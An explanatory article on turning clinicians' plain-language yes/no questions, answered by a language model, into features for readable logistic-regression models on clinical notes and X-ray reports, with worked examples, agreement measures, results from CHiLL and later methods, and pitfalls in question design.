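# Plain-language questions written by experts as model features, and the limits of checking them

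## Reports, features and labels: what the reader needs to know

Much of what a hospital records about its patients is free text, such as X-ray reports, nursing notes and discharge summaries. A statistical model that predicts an outcome, such as death in hospital or a return within 30 days, needs numbers. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, proposed a way to turn the text into numbers. A domain expert writes yes/no questions in plain language, a language model answers every question for every document, and the answers become inputs to a small prediction model that people can read line by line. Usually there are no known correct answers to compare with the language model's, so it is hard to establish whether an input represents what the expert asked about.

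### An invented report and three questions

Here is an invented chest X-ray report of an ordinary kind:

> The heart is enlarged. There are small pleural effusions on both sides and hazy opacity around both hila. No pneumothorax. A pacemaker is in place.

A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The hila are the places where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs, and a pneumothorax is air that has escaped into the space around a lung. Suppose someone wants to predict from such reports whether the patient has pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs themselves. A radiologist suggests three questions that bear on it:

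1. Does this patient have an enlarged heart?
2. Does this patient have a pleural effusion?
3. Does this patient have Kerley B lines?

Kerley B lines are short horizontal lines near the edge of the lung, a sign of fluid in its tissue. Each question is an *expert question*, which defines one feature in plain language. The *answering model* is the language model that reads the report and answers the question. An *intermediate feature* is its answer to one question about one report, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For this report, the first two features should be 1. The report does not mention Kerley B lines, so an answering model that has to pick yes or no will probably pick no, even though the lack of a mention does not establish that the lines are absent.

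Edema is the *target label*, the outcome that the final model learns to predict. The same finding can be a target or a feature, depending on how it is used. McInerney and colleagues dropped pleural effusion from their targets because their radiologist wanted to ask about it as a feature.

A *reference label*, also called ground truth, is a trusted answer. Reference labels for the target are often easy to get. For example, a hospital's own records show which patients came back within 30 days. An intermediate feature has a reference label only if a qualified person has read the report with that question in mind. Labeling a thousand reports for three questions would take 3,000 such answers. Training requires none of them, only the feature values and the target labels. A *faithful feature* is one whose values match what the expert meant by the question, and a model can train well on features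 that are not faithful.

The questions ask about "this patient", but the answering model sees only the text, so the reference label for a feature that comes from a report is the answer a careful reader of the report would give. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) separated what reports state from what X-rays show. Two radiologists read 1,000 reports and marked what each one stated, and a panel of radiologists then examined the X-rays themselves for 500 of the same studies.

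### A linear model by hand

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, its *coefficient*, adds the results to a constant and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3$$

Suppose training produced a constant of −2.0 and coefficients of 0.8 for the enlarged heart, 1.1 for the effusion and 1.9 for Kerley B lines. For the invented report, z = −2.0 + 0.8 + 1.1 + 0 = −0.1, which gives a probability of edema of 0.48. If the answer for Kerley B lines had been yes, z would be 1.8 and the probability 0.86. In this type of model, called *logistic regression*, a coefficient of 1.9 means that a yes multiplies the odds by about 6.7, whatever the other answers are. Anyone can redo the sum and see which answer moved the prediction, but this doesn't show whether that answer was correct.

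### Why clinicians want small models, and where the inputs came from

The best-known argument for readable weights in medicine comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). It describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could stay out of hospital. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 on AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and logistic regression scored 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression, because a rule-learning system in the same project had found that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk. But using it to decide whom to admit would have kept some of the most vulnerable patients out of hospital.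 Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could see the negative weight on asthma and change it. They worried that the neural network might have learned other patterns of this sort that nobody had noticed.

The repair does presuppose that the asthma column records asthma. Changing the weight on a column that records something else would fix nothing.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and reprocessing the data. This does not always hold. In the pneumonia project,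 the gap was 0.09 on one dataset, though only about 0.02 on another. Rudin's argument also depends heavily on having meaningful features, which somebody has to supply.

Clinicians seem to share this preference. For *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians, mostly liver specialists at academic centers, about risk calculators. They wanted few inputs with clear definitions, and were wary of inputs that vary with who fills them in, such as the ASA score, a rating of overall fitness for surgery. Developers still design tools to suit this preference. *PAD Score* (2026), a tool for predicting a clotting disorder in pregnant patients, uses logistic regression so that staff can add up points at the bedside without a computer.

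The inputs to such tools have mostly come from people reading charts, which is slow. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (2025) puts the manual review of 1,336 breast cancer cases at about 1,025 physician hours, or about 46 minutes per case. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 269 notes per patient in its database. Four clinicians took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient by hand and 3.6 minutes when correcting a language model's draft. Their hand-made entries matched the study's reference labels 68% of the time, compared with 89% for the corrected drafts, so hand-extracted data can't be assumed correct either. When people extract the data, adding a feature means sending someone back through every chart, whereas with an answering model the expert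 can add one by writing another question.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a radiologist answers the effusion question yes for 20 reports and no for 80. The answering model outputs yes for 16 of the 20 and, wrongly, for 8 of the 80. The third column of the table shows the usual measures for this case. The last column shows them for the same error rates when the finding is ten times rarer.

| Measure | Meaning | 20 true yes in 100 reports | 20 true yes in 1,000 reports |
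|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of reports whose true answer is yes | 20% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of true yes cases answered yes | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Specificity | share of true no cases answered no | 72/80 = 90% | 882/980 = 90% |
| Precision | share of yes answers that are right | 16/24 = 67% | 16/114 = 14% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.24 |

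With the rarer finding, six out of seven yes answers are wrong, even though the answering model is no worse than before. Accuracy would not reveal this, because a model that always answered no would be right 98% of the time. Chest X-ray findings do vary this much in prevalence. In the training data that Irvin and colleagues released, 40% of studies were positive for pleural effusion and 2.4% for pneumonia.

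AUROC is calculated from graded scores rather than yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, two reports with an effusion might be scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three without one 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each report that has an effusion with each that doesn't gives six pairs. The report with the effusion scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the prevalence or on the cut-off between yes and no, so a feature can have a high AUROC even if most of its yes answers are false alarms once someone applies a cut-off.

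### The records

The main experiments use two public databases from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III holds intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012, including clinicians' notes, for 38,597 adult patients; 11.5% of the adult admissions ended in death (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). MIMIC-CXR holds 227,835 chest X-ray studies with the reports radiologists wrote during routine care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR*). A newer database, MIMIC-IV, covers about 546,000 hospitalizations, according to *M3* (2026).

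MIMIC-III also contains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes that hospitals attach to each stay. Code 414.01, for instance, stands for a form of coronary artery disease. Hospitals record these codes mainly for billing and administration. A researcher who has no clinician's answer to "does this patient have coronary artery disease?" can use the code instead, as a *proxy label*.

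Target labels for X-ray reports usually come from the CheXpert labeller, a program that Irvin and colleagues built from hand-written rules. It covers 14 observations, including edema, pneumonia and support devices such as pacemakers. The program first searches the report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain) and merges the mentions into one label per observation. An observation that the report never mentions stays blank. On the invented report, the labeller should mark effusion positive and pneumothorax negative, and probably leave edema blank.

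The accuracy of the target labels depends on this program, which produces them. Its pooled F1 was 0.97 for detecting that a report mentions an observation and 0.85 for detecting uncertainty, measured against the consensus of two radiologists on 1,000 reports. *CheXbert* (2020) describes a further 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR that two radiologists labelled by hand for the same 14 observations, so reference labels exist for at least a sample of the targets. Of the three questions about the invented report, all but the one about Kerley B lines have close counterparts among the 14 observations.

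### Concept bottleneck models

The idea of predicting through named intermediate quantities predates the use of language models to supply them. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces it to image classifiers from 2009 that relied on visible attributes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its current name. Its main medical example grades arthritis in knee X-rays. A network first predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, which serve as intermediate features. A second stage then predicts the severity of the arthritis from those ten values alone.

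Every training example has three parts: the image $x$, the radiologists' concept labels $c$ and the target $y$. If $g$ is the stage that predicts concepts and $f$ the stage that predicts the target, one version of the training minimizes, over all examples,

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

The first term penalizes errors on the target and the second penalizes errors on each concept, with $\lambda$ setting how much the concepts count. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, this model had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of a network without the bottleneck. Users could also correct the predicted concepts, and when Koh and colleagues replaced two of them with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped less when the second stage was linear, and the researchers could not explain why.

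In a variant with a very small $\lambda$, the model's concept values had drifted away from the real concepts toward whatever helped to predict the target. This leaves room for leakage, which is information about the target beyond what a feature's name covers. Feeding that model the *true* concept values made its predictions slightly worse. It still had a feature named for bone spurs, but the name described the feature's values poorly. Koh and colleagues could detect this because they had concept labels to substitute and compare.

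Those labels take a lot of work to produce. Koh and colleagues list the need for them as a drawback of the design, and *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says they are harder to obtain than target labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say the labels require enormous human effort, but also attribute much of people's trust in these models to them. Later designs do without these labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and a model already trained on images and captions scores how well each concept matches an image.

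Expert questions similarly allow a text model to be trained without concept labels, but a specialist chooses the concepts. Nobody has to label reports for Kerley B lines before training begins. In the 2020 design, however, Koh and colleagues also held some concept labels back from training and used them to measure how accurately the model detected each concept. A developer who never collects such labels can still train the model but has nothing to measure that accuracy against.

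## How an expert's question becomes a number in a model

CHiLL, short for "Crafting High-Level Latents", begins with the outcomes to predict. McInerney and colleagues asked a radiologist on their team for yes/no questions that would help sort chest X-ray reports into the CheXpert categories. This produced 105 features, most grouped under the diagnoses they might support. Edema has 14 questions, such as "Does this patient have a bat wing opacity?", which refers to a haze spreading outward from both hila. Support devices has 24, and lung opacity only two. Some questions appear under more than one diagnosis. An increased cardiothoracic ratio (a heart that is wide relative to the chest) is relevant to both an enlarged heart and edema. Each of the 12 target labels had its own linear model, which received all 105 features regardless of grouping.

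### From a question to a feature

A program puts the report and one question into a prompt template and passes the result to Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following language model that Google released in 2022. McInerney and colleagues needed a model they could run on a single graphics card of their own, because the terms of the MIMIC databases barred them from sending records to OpenAI's GPT-3 service.

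A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. CHiLL uses only the probabilities for the first token after the prompt. Let $P_n(z)$ be the probability of token $z$ after the prompt for question $n$. The *hard answer* is 1 if "yes" is the likeliest of all tokens, and 0 otherwise:

$$f_n^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_z P_n(z) = \text{yes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

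The alternative is to keep the model's degree of confidence, by dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no":

$$f_n^{\text{prob}} = \frac{P_n(\text{yes})}{P_n(\text{yes}) + P_n(\text{no})}$$

Suppose that for the effusion question, "yes" has a probability of 0.72, "no" has 0.08, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The hard answer is 1, and the probability feature is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

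The hard answer and the probability feature can conflict when the most likely token is neither "yes" nor "no". If "unclear" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.35, and "no" 0.15, the hard answer is 0 but the probability feature is 0.70. Dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" also hides how much probability went to other tokens. The feature is 0.75 whether "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 or 0.75 and 0.25.

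The features then go into a logistic regression like the one worked by hand earlier, with one coefficient for each question. McInerney and colleagues fitted it with the default settings of a standard software package, which include a penalty on large coefficients. Only this last step uses the target labels, and it leaves Flan-T5 unchanged.

### One report worked through

Take the invented report from earlier, with the same constant of −2.0 and the same coefficients. The token probabilities are made up.

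| Question | P(yes) | P(no) | Hard answer | Probability feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart? | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Pleural effusion? | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Kerley B lines? | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.9 |

With hard answers, the predicted probability of edema is 0.48, as before. With probability features, z = −2.0 + 0.64 + 0.99 + 0.38 = 0.01, which gives 0.50. (Training on probabilities would give somewhat different coefficients. Using the same ones keeps the comparison simple.)

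The two versions give similar predictions here, but they differ more when the answering model is unsure. Suppose a vaguer report raises the probability of Kerley B lines to 0.45. The hard answer is still no, so that version's prediction stays at 0.48, while the version with probabilities moves to 0.62. If the probability rises to 0.55, the hard answer changes to yes and the prediction jumps to 0.86, while the other version's prediction rises only to 0.66.

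### Long records and the highest value

X-ray reports are usually short, but the notes from an intensive-care stay can run to many pages. CHiLL splits long texts into chunks of 512 tokens, takes at most four of them, asks the question about each chunk separately and keeps the highest value:

$$f_n = \max_k f_n^{(k)}$$

This rule makes sense because diabetes may appear only once in a patient's notes, and one mention should be enough. The CheXpert labeller similarly assigns a positive label after a single positive mention (Irvin and colleagues).

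Because the feature takes the highest score from any chunk, one wrong "yes" is enough to make it wrong. Suppose the question is whether the patient has coronary artery disease, and the four chunks score 0.04, 0.07, 0.93 and 0.05. The third chunk describes the heart disease of the patient's father, so the feature is 0.93 even though the other three answers are correct. Averaging the scores would have given 0.27, but it would also dilute a true finding that appears in only one chunk.

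Small error rates add up under this rule. If the answering model returns a wrong yes for 5% of chunks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes in four chunks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Specificity falls from 95% for a chunk to 81% for a patient. With an error rate of 10% per chunk, specificity for a patient is 66%. Longer notes also have more chunks where an error can occur, so a feature named for a disease could partly measure how much the staff wrote.

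### Results on X-ray reports and readmission

The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals for two of the tasks. For chest X-rays, the AUROC is averaged over the target labels. BERT is an older type of language model. The version used here was pre-trained on clinical notes, and the researchers trained it further on the target labels. The word-count models are logistic regressions that use how often each word appears, with less weight on common words.

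| Inputs or model | Chest X-ray reports | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.991 ± 0.008 | 0.661 ± 0.019 |
| Word counts, 30,000 words | 0.952 ± 0.013 | 0.694 ± 0.019 |
| Word counts, 100 words | 0.881 ± 0.027 | 0.613 ± 0.020 |
| Expert questions, probabilities | 0.889 ± 0.026 | 0.626 ± 0.020 |
| Expert questions, hard answers | 0.828 ± 0.034 | 0.603 ± 0.020 |
| Asking Flan-T5 for the outcome directly | 0.800 ± 0.030 | 0.579 ± 0.020 |

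These scores are dated because they come from Flan-T5, a 2022 model, and current models read clinical text far better. The comparisons between rows still show where a design like this gains and loses performance.

Going through the questions beat asking for the diagnosis directly by 0.089 on average, but a single label accounts for much of that. For "No Finding", which means a normal X-ray, direct asking scored 0.230. That is far below guessing, so Flan-T5 tended to rank abnormal reports above normal ones. Perhaps a yes/no question about having "no finding" confused it. The question-based model scored 0.906 on the same label. Over the 12 labels for which McInerney and colleagues list separate scores, the averages are 0.877 for the questions and 0.775 for direct asking. Without "No Finding" they are 0.874 and 0.824, so the gap halves. Direct asking was better for atelectasis (partial collapse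 of a lung), edema and fracture, and very slightly better for pneumonia. (The separate scores average less than the headline figures. The headline figures would fit if they also counted consolidation and pleural effusion, the two labels that became features, at about 0.95 each.)

Word counts did much better than the questions on X-ray reports, partly because of how the target labels were made. The CheXpert labeller searches each report for set phrases, so a word-count model that reads the same report mostly has to learn which phrases those are. The radiologist's questions for edema are about its signs, so the answers leave out the word "edema", which nearly determines the label. McInerney and colleagues read some of the reports and noticed that they often named the target outright. BERT's further lead over word counts probably comes from handling negation, since the word "edema" also appears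 in "no edema".

The researchers expected word counts to lose their advantage on more natural tasks, such as predicting readmission, where the discharge note doesn't state the outcome. But 30,000 word counts still scored 0.694 on readmission, against 0.626 for the questions. The comparison is lopsided, though, because the question-based model had only 12 questions. Ten were about the most frequent billing codes in the training data, and two were custom questions about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

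The readmission task also separates the loss due to imperfect answers from the loss due to the questions themselves. When McInerney and colleagues used the ten billing codes as features, the score was 0.645. With Flan-T5's answers to the ten corresponding questions, it was 0.614, and adding the two custom questions raised it to 0.626. Imperfect answers therefore lowered the score by about 0.03, but even the recorded codes scored 0.05 below the word counts. Closing that gap would probably have required more questions, or different ones, and not just better answers.

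The questions look better when the number of inputs is roughly equal. On X-ray reports, 105 questions did about as well as 100 words. On readmission, 12 questions matched 100 words, and their lead of 0.013 was well within the error. Someone who wants to read every coefficient might prefer 12 questions to 100 words, but a few questions cannot capture all the information in thousands of words.

### Small training sets and missing features

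McInerney and colleagues also trained the models on growing shares of the data. With few training examples, the question-based models kept up with the fine-tuned BERT and sometimes beat it, but their performance levelled off early, while BERT gained more from additional data. This makes sense because a model with 105 features has only 106 numbers to learn. The question-based models therefore suit a hospital with few labelled cases, but collecting more cases soon stops improving them.

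More features would probably have helped. When the researchers removed features at random from the trained X-ray models, the resulting curve suggested that performance had not yet reached its limit at 105 features. The radiologist came to a similar view after labelling 50 reports by hand and noting many useful findings that no question covered.

The researchers then removed features, starting with those that had the smallest coefficients. Many features contributed to the version with probabilities, while the version with hard answers depended on fewer, probably because many of the signs are rare. If "yes" is never the most likely token for a "Shmoo sign" (a heart shaped like a cartoon character), the hard feature is 0 for every report and a linear model can learn nothing from it, but the probability still varies from report to report.

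### Hard answers or probabilities?

On accuracy alone, probabilities did better on every task that McInerney and colleagues tried. The gain was 0.061 on X-ray reports, where a very small gap separates the two intervals, and 0.023 on readmission, where the intervals overlap considerably.

But the extra information in a probability may be leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a known trade-off in concept models, where hard values limit leakage but lose useful information. Leakage is worst when the same training process adjusts both the concept values and the final prediction. CHiLL avoids this joint training because Flan-T5 is never trained on the target labels. Even so, Flan-T5's probability of "yes" for Kerley B lines might rise a little whenever a report describes a very sick patient, and the linear model would use that.

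A probability is also harder to check than a yes-or-no answer. A radiologist can read a report and say whether "Kerley B lines: no" is right, but it is unclear what would make 0.37 right or wrong. A tool that clinicians fill in at the bedside also has to use answers they can give, such as yes or no.

Current systems differ in how they turn the model's answer into a number. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) uses a formula similar to CHiLL's. Its evaluation program starts the model's reply with a fixed phrase, reads the probabilities of the next token and rescales them over the permitted answers. Other developers ask the model to write a number between 0 and 1, which works without access to token probabilities, and some accept only 0 or 1.

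Neither format distinguishes a "no" documented in the note from missing information. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) therefore allows three answers, "yes", "no" and "not documented", and forbids the LLM to answer "no" just because the note doesn't mention something. A linear model can use these answers if each question gets two columns, one for "yes" and one for "not documented".

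*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested how the handling of missing findings affects six standard risk calculators, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Treating missing findings as normal reduced accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. Keeping them separate as unknown, and asking a simulated clinician about them when necessary, gave 99.8% accuracy with a small local model extracting the inputs. Synthetic notes are probably easier to read than real ones, so the gap between the two accuracy figures is more informative than the 99.8%.

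### The same design in 2026

The strongest reason to revisit the 2023 results is that asking a model directly now works much better. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave recent models discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV without any training examples. For readmission within 30 days, OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached an AUROC of 0.876 and GPT-5 reached 0.863, both higher than the best fine-tuned BERT-type model. These scores are not comparable with CHiLL's 0.579, because the patients are different, the test set has only 200 of them, and a death within 30 days counts as a readmission. But given these scores, it is risky to assume that a linear model trained on the answers to experts' questions will still predict better than a model asked directly.

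The case for the questions then rests mainly on being able to see how a prediction was made. Zhu and colleagues also provide some support for this. Five clinicians rated the best model's written explanations for its readmission predictions 2.80 out of 5 for accuracy and safety, the lowest score of any task in the study. So a model can rank patients well but give poor explanations, whereas in a linear model the calculation itself is the explanation.

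How much accuracy a model loses by using readable features depends on the task. In *Predicting Postpartum Hemorrhage Using Clinical Features Extracted With Large Language Models*, a fine-tuned language model that predicted heavy bleeding after birth directly from notes did best, but standard prediction models that combined extracted features with structured hospital data did nearly as well.

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tests HACHI, the closest successor to CHiLL, on two tasks. In HACHI, an AI agent writes the questions instead of an expert. It picks out phrases in the notes that are associated with the outcome, turns them into candidate yes/no questions, gets answers for every patient and keeps the questions that improve the prediction most. Clinicians and data scientists then review the result, change the instructions and run the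 agent again. This took three or four rounds, each requiring one to two hours of the team's time. The prompt includes each patient's full notes, which averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. The final model is a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.

One of HACHI's models predicts whether a child with a head injury has a traumatic brain injury. It has five questions:

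| Does the note mention the patient … | Coefficient | Share of patients with a yes |
|---|---|---|
| experiencing unconsciousness? | 1.58 | 39% |
| having altered mental status? | 0.73 | 13% |
| experiencing a headache? | 0.25 | 42% |
| experiencing head trauma? | 0.08 | 95% |
| having normal gait? | −0.22 | 56% |

If the answer to the question about unconsciousness is yes, the model's predicted odds of a brain injury are multiplied by about 4.9. A normal gait lowers them by a fifth. The model scored an AUROC of 0.91. PECARN, the rule that emergency departments commonly use, scored 0.75 on the same notes, though its designers meant it to miss as few injuries as possible rather than to rank patients.

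A more informative comparison is with an unrevised list of risk factors, much like CHiLL's questions. Feng and colleagues built such a list mainly from suggestions by OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and the resulting model scored 0.88. For kidney injury after surgery, an unrevised list of 30 questions scored 0.70, and HACHI's ten questions scored 0.73. On later patients from the same hospital, the unrevised list scored 0.67 and HACHI's questions scored 0.76. Revising the questions therefore seems to help, even on data that didn't guide the revision. But no human specialist wrote the unrevised lists, so the comparison can't show how well a good expert would do in one sitting.

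Other developers have removed the expert. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both to write ten yes/no features and to answer them. One call per document returns ten zeros and ones, which go into a logistic regression. The program then shows Haiku the regression's errors and has it replace the weakest features, for up to 15 rounds. The table compares this method's accuracy with Haiku's when it picked the category directly.

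| Task | Ten revised features | Asking directly | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 categories) | 81.3% | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| Emotion in online comments (7 categories) | 41.0% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Credit risk (2 categories) | 69.0% | 50.7% | 62.3% |

Each test split had only about 100 documents, so the small lead on emotions is weak evidence. The credit result is large, but it is weaker evidence about reading text than it seems, because the documents were credit records written out as sentences and the features were mostly thresholds, such as a revolving debt burden above 40. A few lines of ordinary code could compute those features without a language model. The direct approach failed on credit because it called about 81% of applicants risky when only half were.

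To save money, some developers use one model to define the features and another to apply them. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026), GPT-5.4 proposes about 90 features at a time, each with a short list of possible answers, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano applies them to every document, taking about 30 minutes for 80,000 documents. The final model is a set of decision trees, so nobody can redo its calculations by hand. It scored best when it also used word counts and embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text but that people cannot read), so the named features missed some of the useful information in the text, even though a 2026 model chose them.

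Some hospitals still run their own models to protect privacy, as McInerney and colleagues did. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* describes a system that runs Meta's Llama 4 Scout on four local graphics processors to extract yes/no features, such as pain, shortness of breath and impaired mobility, from clinical notes. The system can process 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with 512 per chunk in CHiLL.

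A plain linear model has worked well as the final step. *IDEA* (2026) compared a small neural network with logistic regression on factors judged by a language model, Qwen-3-8B. The network did 0.7 percentage points better on average across three datasets, which was not statistically significant. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) predicted which of two replies had changed someone's mind in an online debate. A logistic regression on 16 features scored by a language model was right 62.1% of the time, and one on 3,205 features from earlier work was right 63.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. With a short list of well-chosen features, a more complicated final model seems to add little, so most of the room for improvement is in the questions and their answers.

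## What a question pins down, and what experts contribute

An expert's question is both the instruction given to the answering model and the only definition of the feature for someone who later reads the coefficients. A question of seven or eight words leaves a lot undefined, and some questions on the CHiLL radiologist's list leave much more undefined than others.

### Four questions from the radiologist's list

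"Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" is among the clearest questions of this kind. Heart size is visible on an X-ray, radiologists comment on it routinely, and a common rule of thumb counts a heart as enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. McInerney and colleagues give it as an example of a feature that people can probably verify. But the question has no rule for borderline or uncertain findings. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "heart size at the upper limit of normal" or "possible mild enlargement" counts as a yes, without either being wrong.

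"Does this patient have a shmoo sign?" is more exact, at least to a radiologist, because the name refers to one particular outline of the heart. But few reports mention it. A report might describe a large left ventricle and a rounded apex, and the question doesn't specify whether that is enough for the answering model to say yes. If it isn't, the correct answer is no for almost every report, including reports on patients whose X-rays do show the sign. The list has several more signs like this, such as the stag's antler sign and the third mogul sign. Questions about them make sense for an X-ray, but the answers for a report may depend mostly on which terms its writer prefers.

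"Is this patient normal?" calls for an overall judgement. A report might describe clear lungs, a healed rib fracture and a pacemaker, and whether that patient is normal depends on why someone wants to know. The other three questions in the group are narrower. One is whether the patient has clear lungs, which a reader could check against a single sentence in the report.

"Is there alveolar blood?" is about the cause of an X-ray finding. When the lung's tiny air sacs (alveoli) fill up, the X-ray shows a pale patch, and blood, pus and water can look much the same. Another question on the list, about "a dense opacity that suggests the airspace filling with pus, water, or blood", is closer to what an X-ray can show. To conclude that the sacs contain blood, a doctor usually needs other evidence, such as the patient coughing up blood. The report may include that evidence, a guess from the radiologist,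 or neither. The model has to answer anyway, so a yes may be its own diagnosis rather than something it found in the report.

The list also covers some things more than once. It has separate questions for alveolar blood and alveolar hemorrhage, which mean the same thing, and for a tube, a gastric tube, a g-tube and a nasogastric tube. Duplicates do little harm to the predictions but make the coefficients harder to read. CHiLL's linear model is trained with a penalty on the squares of its coefficients. If two columns always agree and their combined weight should be 1.6, a single coefficient of 1.6 adds 2.56 to the penalty, while two of 0.8 add only 1.28. Training therefore splits the weight, and a reader sees two moderately important findings instead of one important one.

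### Questions that restate the target

A linear model that predicted death from the answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" would probably do quite well. It would also be pointless to read, because the whole judgement would come from the model that answered the question. McInerney and colleagues use this example and point out that someone would still have to explain what in the record led to a "yes".

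One of their own questions, "Is the condition life-threatening?", comes close to this. They added it and a question about chronic illness to the ten questions about billing codes. The table shows the AUROC before and after this addition, using probability features. The phenotype task is to predict groups of diagnoses, such as shock or chronic kidney disease.

| Task | Ten questions | With the two custom questions | Gain | Asking for the outcome directly |
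|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.752 | 0.806 | 0.054 | 0.816 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.012 | 0.579 |
| Phenotypes | 0.705 | 0.719 | 0.014 | 0.711 |

McInerney and colleagues take these gains as a sign that expert questions help. But the gain is about four times larger for death than for the other two tasks, and asking about life-threatening conditions is close to asking about death itself. With this gain, the model predicts death almost as well as Flan-T5 does when asked directly. With hard answers, the gain on death was only 0.020, so much of the benefit seems to have come from Flan-T5's degree of confidence, which a clinician can't check. The researchers added both questions at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed. Refitting the model without the question about life-threatening conditions would show this.

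The researchers advise writing questions that people can verify in the record wherever possible. The answers should correlate with the outcome, but the question shouldn't paraphrase it, and the features shouldn't correlate strongly with one another. "Is the patient on a ventilator?" would meet these conditions fairly well, because it bears on survival and a reader can find the answer in the notes without judging whether the patient will live. The researchers also caution that clinicians who could verify a feature won't necessarily do so.

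Whether a question restates the target depends on the target. Asking whether the heart is enlarged gives a useful clue to edema, but it restates the target for cardiomegaly, which is the medical term for an enlarged heart. The cardiomegaly model received that feature too. For the label "Enlarged Cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the structures around it, the radiologist's only question was whether the patient had an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette. The model for this label scored 0.764, the lowest of the 12. So a question that restates the target doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the answering model may answer it badly.

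### Vague questions and questions about the note

Some questions are distinct from the target but too vague for two readers to agree on. The radiologist's list includes "Does this patient have an abnormal high density?", and an early version of HACHI's brain injury model included "Does the note mention the patient having a neurological event?" One reader might count fainting as a neurological event and another might not. The coefficient is then fitted to whichever reading the answering model uses, and a clinician who answers the same question at the bedside may use the other. Such a feature is also hard to call faithful or unfaithful, because the expert may not have meant anything definite.

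A question can also be clear but capture how staff write notes. HACHI's early model included "Does the note mention a Glasgow Coma Scale score?" The scale measures how conscious a patient is, from 3 to 15. Two readers would almost always agree on whether the note contains a score. But staff are probably more likely to record one when they already suspect a serious head injury, so a yes partly reflects their suspicion. A feature like this can predict well for years and then stop working when the hospital adopts a template that requires a score for everyone. Comparing two people's separate answers reveals vagueness but not this fault, so someone also has to ask why the note contains the information.

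### A feature whose name and question disagree

In CHiLL's list, the feature "pleural thickening" has the question "Is there pleural tumor?", which is also the question for the feature above it, "pleural tumor". The pleura, the lining around the lungs, often thickens after an infection or other irritation, and most thickening is not a tumor. Both public versions of the paper contain the mismatch.

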